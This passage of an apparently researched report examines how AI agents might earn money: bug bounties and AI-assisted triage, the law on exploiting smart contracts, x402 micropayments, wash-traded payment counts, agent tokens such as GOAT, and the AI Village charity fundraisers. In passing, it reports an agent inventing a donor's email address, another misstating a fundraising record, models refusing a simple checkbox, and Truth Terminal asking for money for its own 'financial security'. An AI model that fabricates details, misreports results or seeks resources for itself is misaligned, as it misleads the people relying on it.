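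Income from bounties varies a lot. The Block reported that researchers on Immunefi received $2.32 million in July, nearly twice the October total. An agent that depends on a few large rewards may have to pay for months of searching between them.

### A flood of reports

Bug bounty platforms are receiving more reports because language models make them easy to write, and the platforms have responded by making it harder to submit one. HackenProof's growing volume, described earlier, is typical. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the start of the surge at HackerOne to February 2026. By the third quarter, HackerOne was receiving 130% more reports than a year earlier. It now requires people to verify their identity before they can submit to a bounty programme. HackerOne's own agents process close to half of all reports and automatically close clear duplicates, spam and reports outside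 a programme's scope.

The software company Elastic runs a second, automated check on the reports that HackerOne passes on. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* puts the typical cost at about $2 per report, for work that would take a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. One model assesses whether a realistic attacker could use the flaw, and another challenges that assessment. If the flaw seems plausible, the system tries to reproduce it. It rejects about 70% of reports without attempting this. In a test on 764 past reports, its decision matched the human one 85% of the time, so it will sometimes misjudge a good report. A person at Elastic still makes the final decision.

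Duplicate reports are harder for an honest agent to avoid. Lee notes that programmes with public source code receive more of them, because several researchers point similar AI tools at the same files. Smart contracts are likely to attract duplicates too, since their code is usually public.

The security training company PentesterLab (2026) describes an agent that two bug hunters, Joseph Thacker and JD, spent five months building. It found 126 flaws, apparently mostly in web applications. Programmes accepted or were still considering 77 of them (61%), rejected 35 as duplicates (28%) and closed the other 14. About 80% of the agent's raw findings were false, so most were never submitted. A second agent, whose only job was to disprove the findings, cut the false share to about 60%.

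HackerOne's figures for 2025 are similar. Autonomous agents filed 560 valid reports, 49% of their submissions, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). HackerOne's *Hai Triage* reports that 60% to 80% of submissions in general are invalid. Agents can therefore do at least as well as the average reporter, though these figures come from before the surge.

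Firedancer now requires reporters to destroy 1 SOL, roughly $80 at the February 2026 price, for each report. Like the Ethereum Foundation's smaller charge, this brings the project no money but makes careless reports expensive.

### The expected value of a report

The average profit from sending a report is

*a* × *R* − *c* − *d*,

where *a* is the chance of acceptance, *R* is the reward, *c* is the cost of producing and checking the report, and *d* is any charge for submitting it. The chance of acceptance depends on duplicates as well as quality. If 70% of an agent's reports describe real flaws that the programme covers, and 72% of those flaws are new, *a* is about 50%.

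Suppose the reward is $2,000 and, as in the earlier example of false alarms, each suspected flaw costs $2 to produce and $50 to check. One operator has a weak agent and submits everything it produces. Another has a better agent, checks every finding and discards four out of five, so each remaining report has cost $260.

| | Weak agent, nothing checked | Better agent, everything checked |
|---|---|---|
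| Chance of acceptance | 1% | 50% |
| Average reward | $20 | $1,000 |
| Cost per report | $2 | $260 |
| Average profit without a charge | $18 | $740 |
| Average profit after destroying 1 SOL | −$62 | $660 |

Without a charge, the first operator makes money by sending 99 bad reports for every good one, while the project pays someone to read them all. Firedancer's charge makes this unprofitable and takes only about a tenth of the second operator's profit. Identity checks also deter spam, because a banned spammer can't simply open another account under a new name.

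The second operator's $660 profit is still too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of searching code that has no flaws. Anthropic's scan of new tokens, described earlier, cost $1,738 per flaw found. Including that cost would turn the profit into a loss of about $1,080. To break even, the operator would need a reward of roughly $4,150, slightly more than the average Immunefi researcher received for all accepted work in October.

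### Two flaws and no reward

The two flaws found in Anthropic's scan could have earned a thief $3,694, but an honest finder would have earned nothing because there was no developer to ask for a reward.

A bounty programme might not have covered the cost of finding the two flaws. A common rule sets the reward for a critical flaw at 10% of the money at risk. Under that rule, the finder would have earned about $370 for both, compared with $3,476 in model costs. To break even at the average cost of $1,738 per flaw, an honest finder would need vulnerable contracts to hold an average of $17,380, ten times as much as a thief would need.

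Timing could have changed the result. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the larger flaw, worth about $2,500 in October, would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's markets held more money. Ten per cent of that would just have covered the cost of an average find. But the agent would have had to look in the right month, and the developer would have had to respond.

Looking for bugs in small, abandoned contracts makes little sense as a business for an agent that won't steal. It has a better chance with large projects that publish their rewards and reply to reports, although other bug hunters will be looking there too.

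### Taking funds "because the code allowed it"

People who take money from a faulty contract sometimes argue that they did nothing wrong, because the contract's code is the only agreement and it allowed the transaction. American prosecutors have mainly used two kinds of law against them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans breaking into a computer or entering parts of it that are off limits. It is unclear how well this ban applies to a smart contract that lets anyone call the faulty function. The wire fraud statute bans using electronic communications to obtain money by deception, and deception was the element missing in the Peraire-Bueno case.

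Exploiting a bug can still lead to prison despite these uncertainties. In 2022, a security engineer named Shakeeb Ahmed took more than $12 million from two decentralised exchanges, using false price data on one of them. He offered to return all but $1.5 million of that exchange's money if it didn't report him. He later pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and in 2024 a New York judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether the code had authorised the withdrawals, but the case shows that keeping part of the money as a self-awarded "bounty" is dangerous.

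Prosecutors still bring such cases. In September 2026, they told a Manhattan jury that a Maryland cybersecurity consultant had stolen about $53 million by exploiting bugs in the exchange Uranium Finance. The defence argued that the government couldn't prove who carried out the exploits, according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

The Mango Markets case is the best-known test of the argument from code. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large futures trade in Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought enough MNGO on several exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold. One of his accounts showed an enormous gain, and Mango's contracts let him borrow about $110 million against it. The price soon collapsed, and he never repaid the loans. Mango's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million as a bounty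 if he returned the rest, but prosecutors charged him. In 2024, a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation.

On 23 May 2025, the trial judge overturned the verdict. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) gives two separate reasons. Prosecutors hadn't sufficiently linked the manipulative trading to New York, where they tried the case. They also hadn't proved that Eisenberg made a false statement, which the wire fraud charge required.

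The first reason is about where the government may hold a trial and doesn't make manipulation legal. The second better supports the argument from code, but only for Eisenberg's dealings with Mango itself. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged his trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, not by what Mango's software allowed. An agent that copied the scheme would also have to trade on other platforms.

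The reversal may not last either. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors appealed in 2026 and argued that the judge had ignored critical evidence. An owner who relied on the ruling would risk prison on a disputed decision by one trial judge.

### Rescuing funds

Sometimes a private report is too slow. If a thief is already emptying a contract, the only way to save the remaining money may be to take it first by exploiting the same flaw. On the blockchain, this looks exactly like theft, and the rescuer could face the same charges as the thief.

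The Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit group of security specialists, wrote a standard agreement, the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, to deal with this problem. A project adopts the agreement in advance and lists the contracts it covers, an address for rescued funds, and the reward, usually a percentage of the money saved up to a maximum. The project also states whether rescuers must give their names. If an attack begins, anyone who follows the terms may take the threatened funds and send them to the listed address. In return, the project promises not to sue.

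The agreement doesn't allow an agent to start an attack just because it has found a flaw that someone might exploit later. It also can't bind prosecutors or people who never agreed to it, though a project's advance permission would make it much harder to argue that the rescuer was a thief. An agent would need to check the terms and the recovery address before an emergency, since a mistake about either could leave it holding other people's money without permission.

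The anonymous volunteer who saved the funds in Anthropic's first contract probably had no such protection. The volunteer acted while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging a rescue with SEAL, and no thief is known to have been attacking the contract at the time. Because the volunteer returned everything, prosecution is unlikely, but the volunteer earned nothing from the rescue.

Research on a private copy carries much less risk. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research.

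### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Exploiting a bug pays better than reporting it for a bounty. A thief can keep everything in a contract and doesn't have to convince a reviewer, report the bug before anyone else or prove an identity. Attackers can also choose the weakest of thousands of contracts, while each project has to protect all of its own. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the amount the best models could steal doubled about every 1.3 months during 2025, although a few large contracts made up most of the totals and the researchers expected the growth to slow.

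Private reports may no longer give developers enough time to fix a flaw before thieves exploit it. The Bitcoin Red Team, whose search the previous section described, privately reported a flaw in BTCPay Server, which merchants use to accept bitcoin. According to In Bitcoin We Trust's *The End of Long Embargoes*, other people had found the same flaw within days and were using it to steal merchants' money. The newsletter is a second-hand and rather sensational source, but Bitcoin Core has decided to keep flaws in its own software secret for less time, which suggests that its developers take the danger seriously.

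*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that cheap analysis may help defenders more than attackers. Attackers already had good reasons to pay for expensive experts, while defenders can now afford to examine all their code. Models can also help defenders write tests and repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, 180 of them highly serious. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources.

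Pesoli and colleagues also point out that a bug doesn't always lead to a successful attack, and that criminals have other methods, such as stolen passwords. Making bugs cheaper to find therefore doesn't increase theft proportionally. The main difficulty for defenders becomes checking and repairing all the flaws that the models find. The researchers' formula for the cost of each accepted repair adds the cost of finding and checking a real flaw to the cost of preparing, reviewing and releasing the repair.

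If finding a suspected flaw costs $2 and checking it costs $50, as assumed earlier, and one in five is real, each real flaw costs $260 to find and confirm. If repairing it takes another $2,000 of work, the total is $2,260. A free model would save only $10 of that. A project with too few developers to make the repairs in time could therefore receive many accurate warnings and still lose its users' money.

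Smart contracts widen the gap between prepared and unprepared owners. Before launch, the owner can search the code privately, with full documentation, and fix any flaw before there is anything to steal. After launch, an owner who can't change the contract may have no good way to act on a correct bug report. AI probably favours defenders of new, well-funded contracts and attackers of old or abandoned ones.

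Better defence leaves less paid work for agents that hunt bounties. A project that can run the same model on its own code for a few dollars has little reason to pay an outsider thousands for the same result. The remaining rewards will go mostly to agents that find flaws the project's own tools miss.

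## Selling services for cryptocurrency

An agent that sells data, computation or finished work can charge for every request, while one that hunts for bugs may search for weeks before anyone owes it money. But the selling agent needs customers, and most of the payments recorded so far moved between wallets that appear to be linked.

### One sale over x402

The most widely used way for an agent to charge is x402, a payment standard that Coinbase released in May 2025. A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. x402 uses code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s but which went largely unused because card fees made small payments uneconomic. The x402 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, took over the standard in April 2026, according to *Web3 x AI Agents*.

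Setting up a shop takes very little work. In an example from Base's *Accepting payments*, the operator installs an add-on and tells the agent to sell its market data at $0.01 per request. Coinbase's *How it works* sets out what happens when another agent wants to buy:

1. The buyer's agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay, and the tokens and networks it accepts.
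3. The buyer's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer 0.01 USDC to that address. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side, which checks it and reports back.
5. The server does the work.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the gas, and the USDC contract moves the cent.
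7. The server sends the data and confirms the payment.

Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains that the buyer's signature covers a single transfer of a fixed amount. So the buyer doesn't give standing permission to withdraw money, and the facilitator can't redirect the payment.

The seller does the work before it gets paid. If the buyer's wallet is empty by step 6, the seller loses what it spent on running the model, though it can still withhold the result. The buyer pays before seeing the data, so it has to trust the seller to send something useful.

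A seller can also let the buyer authorise a maximum payment and then charge only for what the job used. This suits language-model tasks of unpredictable length, but few buyers have used the option. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 11 addresses on the Base network that advertised it and had together earned at most $1,041.

### The price of a request

Let *p* be the price, *m* the model cost, *f* the payment cost and *r* the share of sales refunded. A refund returns the price and requires a second transaction, so the average margin per request is

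*p* − *m* − *f* − *r*(*p* + *f*).

Coinbase charges sellers $0.001 per on-chain transaction after the first 1,000 each month. Suppose the model costs $0.004 per request, the seller refunds 5% of sales, and the agent has fixed costs of $5 a day. The results below ignore the free transactions, which are worth only $1 a month.

| Price | Margin per request | Requests needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.005 | −$0.0003 | No number is enough |
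| $0.01 | $0.00445 | 1,124 |
| $0.10 | $0.08995 | 56 |
| $1.00 | $0.94495 | 6 |

An agent that charges half a cent per request loses money on every sale. Stablecoin Insider's *How to choose an x402 facilitator for USDC* points out that settling many payments in one transaction helps. With 100 payments per transaction, each half-cent request earns $0.00069, and the agent needs about 7,200 sales a day.

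Competitors limit how much an agent can raise its prices. For example, an agent that sells cryptocurrency price data competes with CoinGecko, an established data company whose experimental service, *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)*, requires no account.

### Registries and reviews

A buyer's agent has to find a seller and decide whether to trust it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for Ethereum, proposes three public registries to help with this. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores clients' scores. The third registry is meant to record independent checks, such as a validator rerunning the job, but it had no confirmed deployment on a main network by May 2026.

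The identity token shows which file the agent's owner published. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that it can't show that the advertised services work or are safe. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three networks in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

The reviews are even less informative. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can review it without having bought anything, and an owner can get around this restriction by using a new wallet. A review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent in gas. At most 0.6% of reviews on any of the three networks included proof of payment.

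Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of these scores, so one extreme score can outweigh all the rest. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated, because their wallets traced back to a shared source of funds. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid reviews. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person was behind the reviews, since a wallet company may fund many customers' agents from one account. Under the standard, buyers are supposed to count only reviewers they trust, but a newcomer has no easy way to choose them.

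Secure hardware can prove which program produced an answer, but Allen and colleagues explain that a buyer learns little from this proof if the seller keeps the code secret. They suggest that a language model inside the hardware could inspect the code and publish a rating. How reliable such ratings would be is an open question.

### How much trade there is

The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 100 million x402 transactions on Base within nine months of launch, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Their total value is much less impressive. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with the data firm Artemis, excludes identified test payments and wash trading from its total. Ling and colleagues counted everything on Base, and *Who’s Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the analytics company TRM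 Labs, counts everything on three networks.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent. This contradicts its own totals but may be right for a typical payment. Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. If the same share applies to Visa's total, payments of $1 or less average less than a cent.

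Most of this activity isn't trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced where the payers' money came from and where it went afterwards.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets paying themselves, or money going round a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payments within a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Payments to someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

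In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Operators have a reason to inflate their payment counts because some websites rank services by them, and facilitators covered the gas fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would have cost roughly $356,000 in gas. When the largest facilitator introduced its fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments per day fell by about 684,000, although some of the big campaigns were also winding down that month.

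The ledger doesn't record whether a seller delivered anything, so Ling and colleagues could give only a range for genuine trade, from $188,000 to $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no detected link to the service, and the upper figure covers all payments that weren't provably circular.

To estimate how much of the spending came from agents, Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of this appeared to come from agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. The rest probably came from ordinary scripts, which can use x402 just as easily. Hodge counted payers as agents only if their payments varied in size, so the estimate excludes any agent that paid the same amount each time.

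### Do any sellers make a profit?

In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue, the Bazaar, had 25,163 listings for Base but only 811 payment addresses behind them. Of these addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median earnings were $3.96 in total, less than one day's costs in the $5-a-day example. Only 97 had earned $100 or more, enough to cover at least 20 days.

Registered agents seem to do no better. Among those on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These figures exclude payments through escrow and shared wallets, so some agents earned more.

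None of these studies compares an agent's sales with its running costs. Some of the top earners may be profitable agents, but the studies don't document any. Many sellers may not be agents, since any company can charge for an ordinary web service through x402.

An operator's own sales figures need careful checking, even when every payment is visible on the blockchain. The four main payers of a service called ainalyst made about 8.9 million payments, but only 1,139 went outside the service's group of linked wallets. In one case, the service funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intentions, and some of the transfers could come from real customers. But a list of payments doesn't show that a business is profitable unless the operator also shows that the payers are independent and publishes its bills for models and servers.

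### Cards and blockchains

Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* for paying agents over a blockchain because an agent can open an account without identity papers, a smart contract can hold the payment until the work is done, and very small payments become practical. Card processing fees are an obstacle to small sales. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard US rate of 2.9% plus $0.30. The $0.30 alone is 30 times the price of a one-cent request.

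But a customer can also buy credit in advance. A $20 top-up by card costs the seller $0.88 in fees, or $0.00044 per request when spread over 2,000 one-cent requests. That is less than half of Coinbase's $0.001 fee. The customer has to open an account and trust the seller with the balance, so x402 is more useful for occasional purchases from unfamiliar sellers. Even x402 can cost too much for the smallest sales. One of Xu's examples is a database lookup priced at $0.00001, and settling that payment by itself would cost 100 times the price.

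An agent's lack of a bank account matters less if its owner can open one, and conventional payments can also be automated (see the first section). Allen and colleagues see promise in cryptocurrency's low fees and open access, but say its developers still have to measure its advantage over centralised systems, not just show that agents can pay with it. They also argue that earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed mainly because people disliked deciding whether each item was worth a few cents. Agents could remove that difficulty with any payment system.

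Visa, which earns money from cards, expects people's agents to use cards for ordinary shopping and stablecoins for small payments between programs. The Machine Payments Protocol, built by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, already supports both, though it handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

### Fraud and failed deliveries

A customer who pays by card and receives nothing can ask the bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. Stablecoin Insider's *How to price an x402 API in USDC* notes that a settled USDC payment can't be charged back. This protects honest sellers from false claims, but a cheated buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to give one.

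*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) warns that a fraudulent seller can use a misleading catalogue entry to steer an agent to a malicious service before payment begins. Many other entries do not work. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the Bazaar's Base listings, only 52% returned a working payment request.

For cheap requests, the buyer can treat failures as part of the price. If a share *q* of purchases fails, each successful one costs

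*p* / (1 − *q*).

If 20% of purchases fail, data priced at one cent costs an average of 1.25 cents per successful purchase, and the buying agent can stop using a seller after the first failure. Losing $200 on a large job is more serious, so the buyer might prefer escrow. Xiong and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which the buyer's x402 payment goes to a shared contract. The seller does the work, and an evaluator may check it. The contract then pays the seller, minus fees, or refunds the buyer if the job fails or expires.

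Escrow works best when software can check the result, such as a calculation that comes with a mathematical proof. A smart contract can't determine whether a market report is any good, so someone has to decide, and a dishonest or careless evaluator can wrongly favor the buyer or the seller.

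## Asking for donations and issuing tokens

An agent that can't find customers may still find people willing to give it money. Journalists covering such agents often confuse gifts, charity donations and token purchases, although the money goes to different people in each case.

| Payment | Who gets the money | What the payer gets | Can it pay the agent's bills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to an agent's wallet | Whoever controls the wallet, usually the operator | Nothing | Yes |
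| Donation to a charity the agent promotes | The charity | Nothing, or perhaps a tax deduction | No |
| Purchase of a token linked to the agent | Whoever sells the token, usually another trader | A token to keep or resell | Only if the agent or its operator sells tokens or collects a fee on trades |

### Truth Terminal's $50,000

Truth Terminal is a language model that writes posts for the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer from New Zealand, built it from Meta's Llama model. He had earlier set up a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly and produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about this and showed it to Truth Terminal, which then posted about goatse for months.

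In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began joking with the bot on X. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, the bot asked for money for its own processor, further tuning, "financial security" and a token of appreciation for its creator. It posted a bitcoin address, and Andreessen sent $50,000. He later called the money an unconditional research grant to the bot and Ayrey.

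Ayrey confirmed that he had created the bitcoin wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knowingly gave the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. The gift would cover 27 years of running costs for the $5-a-day agent in earlier examples, but it came from one very rich person who was enjoying the conversation.

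### The GOAT token

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous user of Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain, launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The creator tagged Truth Terminal, which endorsed the token. Many people on X then claimed that an AI had issued its own currency, but Ayrey replied that someone else had made the token.

*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a summary of their podcast, also credits an anonymous developer, but says that the $50,000 sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. The ambition seems to have come first, since International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot described a plan for a token before Andreessen asked for its bitcoin address.

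Truth Terminal became known as a millionaire because traders sent GOAT to a second wallet, which Ayrey appears to have created, and the price rose. DL News valued these gifts at hundreds of thousands of dollars in the week GOAT took off. Their value later passed $1 million, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. That figure was the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, not an amount anyone had paid the bot.

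Ayrey told The Defiant that he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* describes a non-profit set up for this purpose in early 2025, but notes that the project's wiki still lists the entity as in progress.

GOAT's price peaked at $1.35, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. At that price, the whole supply was worth about $1.35 billion on paper. By 24 November 2026, the price had fallen to $0.0102 and the supply was worth $10.2 million, according to Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price*. Ayrey disclosed in 2024 that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000. At the November 2026 price, those tokens would be worth about $12,750.

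### How much a person decided

Ayrey said the bot wrote all its own posts and that he didn't insert messages into its prompts. In July 2024, he said he filtered its replies for bigotry and dangerous information before posting them. In October, DL News reported that he monitored the account and had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture.

Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that he also chose among alternative continuations of the model's text, which is more than a simple veto. If a model writes ten replies and a person publishes one, that choice affects what readers see even though the model wrote every word. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* suggests, only as a guess, that Ayrey also nudged the bot towards Andreessen.

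The bot also needed help with practical tasks. Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* describes an attempt to register a web address for GOAT. The attempt required Ayrey's login codes, and then a person had to fix a fault with the registrar. Truth Terminal shows that a model's writing can attract money, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could raise and manage money alone.

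### Other agents' tokens

GOAT's success encouraged people to issue tokens for agents deliberately. The platform Virtuals Protocol began offering this in October 2024. One of its best-known agents was Luna, a virtual pop singer with a social media following and her own token.

Many launch platforms first sell a new token through a bonding curve, a contract that raises the price with each purchase. Once the sale has raised a set amount, the contract moves the money and remaining tokens to a pool on a decentralised exchange. Very few tokens get that far. *Names without information* (2026) covers 458,174 standard tokens launched on one platform, four.meme, between February and June 2026. Only 0.39% reached a public exchange, and almost 10% never traded. The creators' wallets traced back to 9,139 apparent operators, who launched about 50 tokens each on average. Most of these tokens probably had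 nothing to do with agents, but a new agent's token would face the same competition for buyers.

Agent tokens that did attract buyers lost most of their value after the first wave of interest. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that their combined market value peaked in January 2025 and had fallen by 88% to 99% by the middle of the year, while memecoins in general also fell.

*Web3 x AI Agents* reports milder results over 17 months. Of the 275 tokens at the start, 195 still traded at the end, and the original group had lost 36.4% of its value. The sample includes large infrastructure projects, which can hide the losses of small agents. By the end there were 979 tokens, and the typical one was dormant. Ten tokens accounted for 57.8% of the value, while 39.2% of tokens were worth less than $100,000 each.

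The platform may do better than the agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compared 13 projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of their combined value. Most of the tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million. Trades in the tokens of Virtuals' agents go through the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, so each agent's popularity can create demand for VIRTUAL.

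A token's market value isn't money the agent has raised. An operator can earn money from a token by keeping part of the supply and selling it, or by taxing trades, which some token contracts allow. A 1% tax paid to the agent would cover $5 of daily running costs if people traded $500 of the token a day. That income ends when people stop trading, and owners of the typical agent token seem to stop fairly soon.

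People who buy an agent's token often don't get a share of the agent's earnings. A token gives its holder a claim on the agent's wallet only if a contract or legal agreement creates one. Solana Compass notes that no token gives its holder a claim on Truth Terminal or its wallet.

### Turning tokens into cash

Suppose strangers give an agent 50 million units of a new token with a total supply of one billion. The token trades only in a pool that holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, so its price is one cent. At that price, the agent's holding is listed at $500,000 and the whole supply at $10 million, although the pool contains only $100,000.

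With the constant-product rule from the section on trading, a sale of tokens with a listed value of *V* into a pool that holds *y* dollars brings in, before fees,

*V* × *y* / (*V* + *y*).

| Tokens sold at once | Listed value | Cash received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $9,091 | 0.83 cents |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.25 cents |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $83,333 | 0.03 cents |

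If the agent sells its whole holding, it gets a sixth of the listed value and the price falls by 97%. However many tokens it sells, it can't take out more than the $100,000 in the pool unless new buyers add money.

GOAT has a similar problem. Its pools held about $523,000 on 24 November, roughly half of it in GOAT itself. If they worked as one simple pool, a holding worth $1 million at the listed price would sell for about $207,000. The estimate is rough because GOAT also trades on centralised exchanges, and because Solana Compass lists one inactive pool as larger than its total for all GOAT pools.

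Selling slowly gives new buyers time to arrive, but traders bought only about $52,000 of GOAT that day. At that rate, an agent that made every sale in the market would need about 19 days to sell $1 million worth, even if the price didn't fall. The price probably would fall, since anyone can watch the agent's wallet and sell first.

Selling privately at an agreed price can avoid this problem. Solana Compass reports that in January 2025 Ayrey privately sold some of the wallet's Fartcoin, another token that strangers had created from the bot's ideas. But a private sale still requires a buyer who wants a large number of tokens. Andreessen's bitcoin was far more useful for paying bills, because $50,000 is a tiny amount in the bitcoin market.

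### The AI Village fundraiser

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models pursue open-ended goals while people watch online. In its first season, in 2025, four agents had 30 days to raise money for a charity of their choice. Each agent had its own computer and worked about two hours a day, and all four shared a chat room with the viewers.

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A to children, and opened a page on JustGiving, a donation website. They later added a page for the Malaria Consortium because cross-border restrictions kept some European supporters from giving to the first charity. JustGiving passed the donations to the charities, so the agents needed no cryptocurrency wallet and never held the money.

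Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* rates Claude 3.7 Sonnet as clearly the best fundraiser. The model set up the first donation page, ran an account on Twitter (now X), answered questions from the public and sent a press release. It also drafted thank-you emails to donors, but had no addresses and made one up. Reddit suspended the agent o1 for being a bot, and some Claude models refused to tick a box stating "I am not a robot". The agents spent much of their time writing documents and progress trackers that brought in no money.

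The agents aimed to raise $3,500 for each charity but fell well short. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal by the agents, reports $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium. That is $1,984 in total, or about $76 per supporter.

This would have lost money as a business. If the four agents had kept a 10% fee, they would have earned $198 in 30 days, or $6.61 a day between them. At $5 a day each, they would have cost $20 a day.

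The organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much more capable models, this time for Doctors Without Borders, but the agents raised only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) explains that people watching the experiment were the main source of donations in 2025. Fewer people were excited by it the second time, and viewers could no longer talk to the agents or help them in the chat.

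The new agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they mostly promoted the appeal to other AIs. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

The two fundraisers had different charities, models and rules, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. But Tekofsky's explanation fits the results well, because the agents' work improved while donations fell by about three-quarters. Much of the money in 2025 was probably a response to the experiment itself, and an ordinary operator couldn't count on getting the same response.

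### Fake appeals and honest ones

Thieves can also profit from an agent's audience. In late October 2024, a hacker took over Ayrey's personal X account and promoted a fraudulent token. Protos reports that followers bought about $400,000 of it, while Solana Compass cites an estimate that the attackers made about $600,000. Another hacker apparently seized the GOAT website and used it to steal from visitors. Spending rules on the agent's wallet can't prevent these thefts, because the victims send money from their own wallets. An operator can reduce the risk by publishing the agent's real addresses in several places and protecting the accounts that announce them.

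An agent can also mislead donors by mistake. During the 2026 fundraiser, the agent gemini-3-1-pro treated $280 as a milestone because it had seen a total of $232 for the previous year on one agent's page. Its later correction, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, gave the true total of $1,984. By then 12 people had given $320. An operator who knowingly used a false record to raise money could face a fraud claim.

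The safest practice is to state that an AI is asking, who controls the money and what the money will pay for. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* introduced the fundraisers as a team of AI agents in its opening lines. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to ensure people know when they are talking to one, unless this is obvious. California bans using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That law doesn't mention donations, but lying to donors about where their money will go can be fraud whether a person or a program writes the appeal.

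About 40 US states require charities to register before they ask residents for money, and many also regulate paid fundraisers. An agent that sends donors to a registered charity's own page leaves most of this work to the charity and the donation website. If the agent collects money in its own wallet and promises to pass it on, its operator may have to register, keep records and prove that the charity received everything. A gift towards the agent's running costs normally isn't a charitable donation, so the appeal shouldn't describe it as one.

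### When a token sale falls under securities law

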